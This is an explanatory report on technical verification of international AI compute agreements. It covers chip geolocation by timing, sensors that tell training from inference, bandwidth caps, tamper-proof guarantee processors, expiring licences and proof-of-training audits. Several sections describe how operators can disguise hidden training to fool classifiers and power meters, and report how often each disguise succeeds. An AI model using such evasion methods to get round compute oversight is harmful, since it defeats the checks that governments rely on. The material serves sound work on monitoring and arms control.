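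Inspections have weaknesses too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying the real machines' labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A timing check would probably have exposed the replicas quickly, since they can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip sign a statement of its identity.

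They also propose a method that doesn't require visiting the data centre. The verifier picks serial numbers at random and gives owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs, so a few extra removals would be a small burden.

| Method | What it costs | How a cheat might beat it | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald |
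|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | Firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | Extract a key, or take over landmarks | High |
| Site visit | Inspectors' time and travel for each site | Dummy servers, copied labels | High |
| Live video | Cameras or a guided tour, plus an auditor's time | Staged rooms, AI-generated video | Medium |
| Random return | Shipping, and trained staff at embassies | Replicas, swapped serial numbers | High |
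| Export paperwork | Document review | Forged records, shell companies | Low |

Company attestations, in which a firm certifies that its chips are all accounted for, cost even less than visits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft of a bill before Congress, would accept them as an alternative to audits or timing checks, but only from companies headquartered in the United States that keep continuous and secure control of the chips. This is reasonable for a large American cloud company with a lot to lose if regulators catch it lying. Attestations would be close to worthless between rival governments, because a company's own government may want it to lie.

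### The work that is left

Proving where a chip is relies on old physics and cryptography. Companies already use timed pings to check which country holds their data. Scott Best, a security engineer at the chip company Rambus, told Semiconductor Engineering that checking whether the pings are genuine is "solvable with authenticated network connectivity." Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

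The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington group, calls location checks unreliable and ineffective on a large scale. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the checks but concedes that software-only versions are easier to fake than those built into tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smugglers, because a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once.

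How long the remaining work takes depends mainly on the opponent. IAPS has suggested that the tracking features could be working in as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald consider the method feasible in about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. They assume the opponent is a hostile government and suspect that new chips may be necessary, partly because the H100 probably doesn't do enough to stop its owner from reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware.

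None of the remaining work looks like a task for advanced AI. Engineers have to write the firmware, install the landmarks, measure the normal delays between them and decide where to add more. Calculating a position from many delays is ordinary numerical optimisation. IAPS lists some open research questions, such as how to detect a cheat's use of dark fibre, and AI might help answer them. But a verifier can largely avoid the dark fibre problem by using strict limits and paying for more landmarks.

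AI already helps with this work. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) reports using language models to generate ideas and experimental code, which people then reviewed. AI agents could also investigate the false alarms that strict limits produce, for instance by checking a slow reply against that day's reports of network faults. More capable AI would probably save the most labour in attacking the firmware to find flaws before a cheat does.

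The H100s and other older chips already in use would need a firmware update, and their owners would have to install it. Cloud companies that want Nvidia's newest chips will probably install it. Someone who bought smuggled H100s two years ago has a strong incentive to keep them offline or leave the old firmware in place, and a better timing method would not change that.

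## Checking what chips do with inspectors, sensors and network limits

Once verifiers know where the chips are, they still have to learn what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out, called layers. The paper draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

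| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip's own log of its work | Owner or supplier may have compromised the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use or other physical signals that don't fit the declared work | Technical problems remain, and analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
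| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including a hidden site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Anything that spies, hacking or intercepted messages turn up | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

On-chip features would give the fullest view of what chips do, but governments might have to replace many installed chips to use them. The other five layers can work with existing chips.

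Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. If each of 200 people who knew about a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people it would be 18%, and a government could lower it further by picking people it trusts. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until there has been much more research.

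### Telling training from inference

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user. Sensors can often distinguish it from training because chips behave differently during each.

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on some data. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, it works out how to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Then it updates them. Inference needs only forward passes. The update is especially easy to recognise, because the chip probably spends most of it waiting for memory, and its power use dips. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the power use of the whole building rises and falls about once a second.

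Some inference looks much like training at any one moment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 configurations of non-training work and found that 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic typical of training. Their classifier therefore also tracks how readings change over several seconds. Once a second, it takes nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They trained it on about 1,400 runs across nine types of chip, and it correctly told training from other work 98.2% of the time.

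The operator's own software collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay readings recorded during permitted work. An inspector can avoid this by clamping a current probe around the cable that powers the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 running 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used five seconds of current measurements to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

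### When the operator hides the training

Rahman and Tajdari also invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them, over five rounds. The original classifier completely missed one disguise, which used a feedback controller to regulate how busy the chip looked. Retraining on examples of a disguise raised detection to 100%, so disguises the classifier had not seen were a harder test. When the disguise was new and the attacker knew how the previous classifier worked, the retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of disguised training. Disguised training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, because the chips have to exchange data. This is reassuring for large runs, but the largest machine tested had only eight chips.

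Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training, including slowing the chip down and mixing in decoy inference. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which mixed inference with a method that trains only a small add-on to the model, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

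These classifiers are trained on examples of cheating, so they can miss new kinds. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training under all five disguises he tried. When he hid 188 short episodes of training among inference, it caught them all, typically within three seconds.

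The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because the operator can run training while the inspector makes it. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid the best-disguised run. The alarm still caught undisguised training and stayed silent during permitted work, so an obvious test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors therefore have to watch the recording being made and test the alarm with well-disguised training. They also need to return, because an alarm based on one session's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

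False alarms could be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, most of it idle time. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but a routine software update might also set off every chip's alarm at once. The method flags undeclared work of any kind, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

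One meter on the building's power supply might be enough to find a large training run, which would save the work of clamping a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using a method from sonar that tracks the once-a-second rhythm in power draw as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

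Only one of the eight simulated disguises could reliably hide a large share of the training, by drastically varying the amount of work in each step. Its strongest form escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, and in small-scale experiments it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. It escaped only at certain rhythms, but an operator could try to choose one of them. A large battery could also smooth the building's power use, although inspectors could put their meter between the battery and the chips.

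If disguising training doubled its cost, that might deter a commercial developer from cheating. It would matter less to a government with billions to spend, and it falls far short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want. The sensors are more useful because they often detect the disguised training anyway, but almost all the evidence for this comes from single chips, small groups of chips or simulations.

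The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers increasingly make models more capable by using more compute at inference, and that the two workloads may come to look more alike. If an agreement permits small training runs, a sensor also has to measure the amount of training as well as detect it.

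### How much work a power meter can miss

Every calculation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies so much that electricity use gives a verifier only a rough measure of how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found a range of about 25 to 1 on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on how precisely the chip represented numbers and partly on the data.

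The energy a chip uses depends partly on the data it processes, and an operator can use this to cheat. In one demonstration, an honest job and a cheating job used the same total energy. The honest job ran its declared calculations on data that took a lot of energy to process. The cheating job ran the same number of calculations on data that took less, and spent the saved energy on hidden work. The hidden work came to as much as 41% of what the chip could have done in that time. The theoretical limit was calculated at 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use less precise numbers and run faster.

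The limit falls to about 6% if the verifier can also rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make some assumptions about the hidden work. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed without trusting the operator. If the 6% also held for a whole site, which Kimpson and colleagues leave open, a site with 100,000 chips could still hide the work of 6,000. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of hidden clusters, those chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Power meters therefore seem better for detecting a large training run than for proving how much computing took place.

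### Narrowing the links between chips

Inspectors can make large-scale training impractical by limiting the network links between groups of chips, instead of inferring what the chips are doing. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips has fast links within it but only a slow link to everything outside. The group can run a large model for users, because questions and answers are short pieces of text, but it cannot easily combine its work with that of other groups. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access and monitoring, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

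A limit on the network bandwidth between groups of chips could leave enough for running a model while making training across groups impractically slow. A token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, takes up at most about four bytes, so a group handling 100,000 tokens a second needs about 0.4 MB/s. That fits under an illustrative limit of 1 MB/s. Training across groups requires them to exchange gradients, the adjustments that the backward pass calculates, one for each parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 TB, which would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, under the same limit. A run with 10,000 exchanges would take more than 600 years.

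However, groups don't have to exchange everything at every step. Suppose each group trains separately for 500 steps and then sends a summary compressed to a hundredth of the size. Ten thousand steps would then need only 20 exchanges of 20 GB each, which the link could carry in under five days. A model of this size probably wouldn't learn as well with so little communication, but the example shows how much the limit's effect depends on training methods. Inspectors couldn't tighten the limit much, because ordinary users already need almost half the link.

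The limit also doesn't restrict training inside one group. Under the same assumptions as before, 128 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in Scher's draft treaty, in four and a half months. Reaching 10²⁵ would take nearly four years. A strict treaty would need smaller groups, or sensors in addition to the limit.

Honest operators would lose some uses of their chips. A 1 MB/s link can carry only one or two high-definition video streams, so a video generator would be unworkable. Loading a new trillion-parameter model over that link would take 23 days, so operators would need inspectors to supervise a faster connection each time.

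Inspectors could also record what passes through the link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would take timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The design is still schematic. A hidden job could store its results inside the building until someone carried them out on a disk, so the data centre would also need guards at its doors.

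### What inspectors can replace

Scher and Thiergart's claim that access can replace technology is easiest to defend for chips that are switched off. Even the coldest idle A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured drew 63 watts, so 10,000 idle chips would draw more than 600 kilowatts. With existing technology, inspectors can cut the power supply, seal the switches, look for batteries and generators, and leave cameras behind.

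A treaty can therefore use shutdown as the fallback. If an operator cannot show what some chips are doing, the chips stay off until it can. Idle chips are expensive, so this also gives the operator a reason to help develop better monitoring. If H100s last five years, leaving $250 million worth of them switched off wastes about $140,000 a day, not counting lost income.

Chips that keep running are harder to check, since an inspector can't tell what a server is calculating by looking at it. The simplest solution is to have inspectors read the operator's code, install it from a clean copy and start every job themselves. This requires skilled people more than new technology. Staffing ten posts around the clock at each of Epoch AI's 86 sites, with five people per post, would take about 4,300 people. Some doubt would remain, because a hostile government might hide training in code that looks innocent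 or tamper with the chips' firmware.

The larger objection is that inspectors with this much access could learn how a rival's best models work, and perhaps what its military does with them. Governments might accept a compromise. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests that temporary access to sample workloads would let verifiers learn what permitted work looks like, and then monitor it from outside much more effectively. Kimpson's method is similar, in that inspectors need to be present for the recordings but can rely on a probe afterwards.

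Probes can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so a verifier could use a much slower probe, which would probably reveal less.

Most of what remains to be invented would therefore let owners keep using their chips without revealing their secrets. The list in Baker and colleagues' report includes tamper-proof enclosures for servers, better ways to detect data designed to fool the checks, and small computing clusters that both sides trust. Governments could do without much of this technology if they were willing to give up either the secrecy or the use of the chips.

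### Where AI helps

Nobody could watch the current of thousands of chips by eye, so trained classifiers are useful here. The methods behind them are old. Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, a method from 2001 in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer. Kimpson used a related method from 2008, and the sonar technique for detecting AI training from a building's power use dates from 1990.

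More capable AI mainly saves labour. Kimpson, Baker and Graham report that they used language models, mostly Claude Opus 5, to write and debug the code for their study of hidden compute, but derived the mathematics themselves. AI agents could also invent disguises and test them against a classifier, extending the contest that Rahman and Tajdari ran by hand. All the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's study took about 117 GPU-hours, less than a day on one eight-chip server, so many more rounds would be feasible.

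Better data would probably help more than better AI. Kimpson and his colleagues simulated a data centre because operators keep measurements of real ones private and the team lacked the equipment to measure many chips training together. If a company let researchers put a meter on a working cluster of several thousand chips and try to hide training from the meter, the results could settle much of the doubt about these sensors.

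## Building rules into the chip

Unlike a power meter, a secure processor in or beside the chip could stop the work it detects, provided the chip's owner can't tamper with the processor. AI chips already contain some of the necessary parts, which manufacturers added mainly to protect cloud customers' data.

### Protections that chips already have

Secure boot controls which firmware a chip starts with. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with a private key, and the chip checks the signature before it runs the code. Someone who edits the firmware can't sign the new version without that key, so the chip won't run it. Older releases with known flaws still have valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a further safeguard, rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and runs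 only newer firmware.

If owners could swap the chip's signature-checking key for their own, they could sign anything. A hardware root of trust prevents this by keeping the chip's basic keys where nobody can change them. Nvidia fuses them into each H100 at manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which relies here on a report by the think tank RAND.

Attestation is a signed integrity check, like the one Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs once a day. The chip signs a hash of its firmware, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any of the code changes.

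Confidential computing runs a customer's code in an area of the chip that the machine's operator can't read or alter, and encrypts data on its way in and out. The H100 can do this, but perhaps not at the scale of a large training run. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's version was still in early access and couldn't cover work spread across several servers. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would remove some of the limits. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the lack of support for several chips working together as the main limitation, but it cited an account from 2025, so this may be out of date.

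Cloud customers use these features to protect their data from the company that runs the machine. Under a treaty, that company is the party being checked, and it can open the machine at any time. The RAND report warned that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." Attestation also lets a verifier confirm only that approved software ran on a chip. It can't stop the operator from running something else on the same chip the next day. The verifier would see only a gap in the records, and only for chips it knew about.

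### Permits that run out

Offline licensing would let an outside authority decide whether a chip runs at all. The published designs work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the authority.
2. The authority signs a permit that contains the number and an amount of use, such as a count of clock cycles.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and adds the amount to its allowance.
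4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down drastically.

Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old permit or copy one from another chip. The scheme is "offline" because the permit can arrive by any route. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that isolated sites could receive permits through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so no secrets can leave through it.

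A chip's owner controls which signals reach the chip and could block a remote order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore treats refusing to renew a permit as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

Longer permits let a violator do more computation after the authority decides to act. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of hidden clusters, 10,000 H100s with fresh 90-day permits could still do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Weekly permits would cut this to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but operators would have to load new ones every week. The chip also needs a trustworthy way to measure use. If it counts only its working cycles, an owner can leave it idle and save the allowance for a forbidden run.

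The most detailed design, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block checks permits independently and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. A block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether such small blocks leave enough room for protection against attack. RAND described a version in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, and noted that Intel already sells processors with extra features that customers unlock with a licence. However, Intel doesn't have to protect those features from customers with a government's resources, who could spend billions on breaking the lock.

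A permit doesn't show what the chip does under it, so the authority would still need inspectors, sensors or records from the chip to decide whether to renew it.

### A processor that guards the chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would build those records into the machine. David Dalrymple developed the concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports on it. The design pairs the AI chip with a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that checks the chip's work against agreed rules, and seals both in a protective enclosure.

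In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through an interlock, a point that the guarantee processor controls. Engineers then don't have to trust the AI chip or understand its inner workings. The extra computing power needed depends on where they put the interlock. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its memory, 900 GB with neighbouring chips and 128 GB over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own, compared with 3% for the links to neighbours and 0.5% for the outer connection.

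Encryption also lets the guarantee processor control which chips work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor makes a new key, encrypts its chip's output with it, and gives the key only to the declared recipients' guarantee processors. Other chips can't read the data. An agreement could use this to limit the size of a cluster.

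To count the FLOP behind a model, the processors attach a log to the data they send. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the total is 3,000. With only one running total in the log, A might count its own 2,000 twice and report 5,000. Each processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and updates an entry only when it receives a higher figure for that chip. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 MB.

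The count has to include earlier computation hidden in data loaded from outside. A developer could stop a run just below the limit, save the half-trained model and load it later as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where large files came from, or that the system could delay loading them. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who kept restarting from saved models would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

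None of this works if the owner can disconnect the guarantee processor. The enclosure therefore contains tamper sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when something breaks it. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine. If they detect a breach, the enclosure erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign records. It can also destroy the chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. A simpler, tamper-evident enclosure only shows inspectors afterwards that someone opened it. Petrie and Aarne think such an enclosure is enough for checking past work, but not for making sure chips follow a rule in future.

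The rules are software. A guarantee processor installs an update only after verifying signatures from enough approved parties, for instance four out of five governments. Routine changes could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement, and an update could change the list of signers. Rules can expire, perhaps every three months, so owners can't keep using an old version forever.

If an agreement between two rivals makes the chips' rules expire and requires both sides to sign every update, either side could halt the chips on both sides by refusing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a permanent baseline as a fallback, which would always allow approved models to run and computing in clusters too small to be dangerous. The designers would have to get the baseline right the first time, because nobody could reliably make owners install a correction.

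### What it could certify or block

A guarantee processor could certify that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure, the model's design or its data. It could also certify which chips had received a copy of the model, or that a particular safety test had run. To show that a company did no secret training, the processors would list every job and every idle period, and check that these add up to the full capacity of the company's chips.

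If the parties also want enforcement, the processor could block any operation that would take a training run over the limit. It could also encrypt a finished model so that it would run only on approved chips with agreed safeguards.

Some rules depend on facts that the hardware can't detect. The computation is the same whether someone looks for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. A developer could also train several models, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system that the processors can't easily recognise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that this would produce a weaker system than one large run, so negotiators could allow for it by setting the limit lower.

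Dalrymple first imagined chips that would enforce the agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority had to know who owned them or where they were. He and his co-authors later concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Many safety rules are too vague for a chip to check, and nobody could justify that much trust in hardware without years of real use. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

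### Adding it to existing servers or designing new chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions.

| Option | What changes | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip design | The guarantee processor becomes part of the chip or its circuit board | The chip's designer, years in advance | Can't reach chips already in use |
| Retrofit | Servers get a new network card, management module or plug-in device, and an enclosure | The data centre and the maker of the new part | Owners can disconnect it more easily |
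| Firmware update | Small processors already on the chip take on the extra job | The manufacturer, which must sign the update | Relies on existing protections, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Software | A protected program on the server's main processor records the work | Mainly the AI developer | Can't stop the owner from running something else |

New chips would give the best security, because the signals that matter would never leave the silicon. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

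The most promising part to retrofit is the network card, which handles all traffic between a server and the wider cluster. Operators can already replace it, as Amazon does in the Nvidia racks it buys. Amazon also uses similar cards to keep its cloud customers' work separate. A guarantee processor on the card would miss work that stays inside one rack, unless it could also read the chips' memory. Nvidia's chips allow this kind of access, but a skilled owner might be able to fake the readings.

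Larger enclosures, around a server or a whole rack, also suit retrofitting because engineers don't have to fit them closely to each type of chip. But one successful break-in exposes many chips, and a fault in any of them may mean opening the enclosure. Spare chips inside could postpone repairs.

### What exists and how well it holds up

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. The ratings come from one researcher's literature survey, with no new tests, and follow the more cautious source where accounts differ. No mechanism that would enforce a rule inside the chip is rated closer to deployment than "requires R&D". The table groups these mechanisms with existing parts and prototypes.

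| Status | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| In products now | Secure boot, fused keys and attestation on the H100; confidential computing on a small scale; counters that tally a chip's operations, though designers meant them for debugging |
| Near-term | Remote checks built on the attestation features of commercial chips |
| Early prototypes | A flexHEG device that measures power use; tests of a model in which the model and the questions both stay secret |
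| Proposals that need R&D | Tamper-resistant FLOP counting, hardware-enforced licences, off-switches, the full flexHEG design, attestation that would withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign; limits on networking built into the chip |

The flexHEG prototype is still far from the full design. Petrie and colleagues planned it as a demonstration built from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost under $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and they did not expect it to meet all their security requirements.

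Protected hardware already on sale has known weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly found that protected areas in Intel's main processors could leak secrets through side effects of computation, or fail when something disturbed the processor. Vendors of confidential computing generally don't claim to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The best enclosures on the market, which IBM and Private Machines sell for cryptographic processors, have no publicly known break, although researchers defeated an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

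That cost matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes opening and altering that many one by one as economically implausible, even for a state. A flaw planted in the design or at the factory would be more serious because it would affect every chip in the production run. A thief trying to copy a powerful model out of the system might need to break only one device.

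### Backdoors and kill switches

A government that relies on a guarantee processor made in a rival's factory has to worry about a backdoor, a hidden way for the rival to spy on its chips or disable them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They propose that both sides publish the design, justify every choice to each other's experts, and use a microscope to check randomly chosen finished chips against the design.

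Rivals who can't work together even that closely could each supply a guarantee processor, with the AI chip running only when both processors agree. Neither side could then cheat alone, but either could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Three processors with a majority vote would fix this, if the rivals could find a third manufacturer they both trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the added overhead might be tolerable if, for example, the total rose from 5% to 10%.

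These replies are more convincing for the processor than for the enclosure. Engineers can use formal verification to prove a small circuit design correct, but they have no comparable proof that an enclosure will keep out every tool. The best enclosures also rely partly on their manufacturers keeping the details secret, which an open project couldn't do. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need a completely new joint design. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other side's chips, so each would have good reason to make them strong.

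Publishing the design doesn't answer the objection to kill switches, because the chip is meant to stop working when its permit expires. Whoever signs permits has power over every chip that needs one, and today that power would probably fall to the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that better engineering alone can't solve this problem, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't remotely shut down a member's nuclear plants. Governments might also abuse the system at home, for instance to protect established companies or suppress independent research.

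Requiring several governments to sign makes abuse harder, and the permanent baseline limits the damage. A simpler solution is to leave enforcement out. The guarantee processor would only sign records for the owner to hand over, and could not stop the chip. The other side would have to notice a violation or a missing record and decide how to respond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes a compromise in which owners lock their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, on condition that their rivals do the same. The two sides could lock a fraction of their chips at a time.

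For a first agreement between the United States and China, chips that keep records but don't enforce rules seem the most realistic choice. Neither government would have to give the other a way to switch off its chips, and tamper-evident enclosures might be good enough.

### The unfinished work

The table lists the remaining jobs, most of them from the flexHEG reports, and sorts them by what seems most likely to delay each one.

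| Main limit | Job | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design labour | Guarantee processor | Adapt an open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, and give it a reliable clock and protection against leaks |
| Design labour | Encrypted links | Encrypt traffic between chips without slowing training much |
| Design labour | Job records | Summarise the work of large clusters, since 100,000 chips could produce 1 GB of logs a second |
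| Design labour | Rule checks | Write software that recognises forbidden work, and have people try to fool it |
| Design labour | Updates | Plan for faulty updates and for lost or stolen signing keys |
| Physical protection | Enclosure | Seal the chip while letting out heat and leaving room for fast cables |
| Physical protection | Tamper sensors | Detect break-ins with hardly any false alarms |
| Physical protection | Disabling the chip | Find a method that nobody can reverse or trigger from a distance |
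| Physical protection | Security rating | Estimate what a state would have to spend to defeat one device |
| Factory time | Retrofit parts | Make them in large numbers and install them |
| Factory time | New chips | Add the guarantee processor to the next designs and replace older chips |
| Factory time | Production checks | Monitor the factories and test random samples |
| Agreement by rivals | Common design | Adopt an existing design, create one together, or combine parts from each side |
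| Agreement by rivals | Signers | Decide who approves updates and what happens when they disagree |
| Agreement by rivals | Coverage | Decide which chips must have the hardware |

Engineers can start most of the design work now with open-source parts, and AI could replace more human labour here than in any other part of the list. The firmware route is an exception because only the manufacturer can sign the code.

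Physical protection needs laboratory work. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 2 cm layer of copper between an H100-sized chip producing 700 watts and its cooling would make the chip about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the layer. Newer chips produce up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure is designed to destroy the chip, false alarms are also a problem. If one sensor system in a thousand misfired each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 of them, worth at least $2.5 million at H100 prices.

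Some factory time would go to inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, or 95% if 3,000 were compromised, though the test would still have to recognise the flaw.

Rivals could agree on the hardware before they agree on any limits for AI, because the rules are added later as software. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a makeshift standard based on existing products, and to work on a trusted design while that standard is in use.

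## Proving how a model was trained

A developer may have to show a rival government how it trained a model without handing over the model, its data or its code. It can keep records and let a verifier redo randomly chosen parts of the run, produce a mathematical proof that it did the calculations correctly, or have its chips sign a certificate of what they ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature.

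### Keeping records and redoing parts of the run

Keeping records of training began as a way to settle who owned a model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves checkpoints, or copies of the model's parameters, at regular intervals during training. A thief would have only the finished model. To test a claim of ownership, a verifier picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second in each pair, and checks whether the result is close to the second.

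Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this idea to treaties. His scheme goes roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its plan by recording hashes of the settings and of the training data in order. It can't change the plan later without changing the hashes.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints. At random moments, each chip's firmware also freezes the chip briefly and stores a hash of the part of the model in its memory.
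3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier hashes of its complete record, the training transcript, which consists of the settings, data and checkpoints.
4. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and ask which transcript explains each one.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier reruns random segments of the transcript and checks whether the run broke any rules.

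The hashes stored on the chips tie the transcript to what the hardware did. Without them, a developer could present an accurate record of a different, permitted run. The chips must record the hashes at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model before each recording.

Inspectors would need to visit only a small share of chips. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. Covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

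Those inspections need firmware that the owner can't tamper with, which does not exist yet. Rerunning segments of the training is possible without it, and researchers have continued to develop that part. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system in which a customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training method, and a contractor does the training and commits to its record. A random draw then selects the segments that a committee will rerun, and the contractor is paid only if every one passes. Committing to the record before the draw is also the right order for a treaty, but a treaty verifier would be checking a developer that wants to keep secret what this customer publishes.

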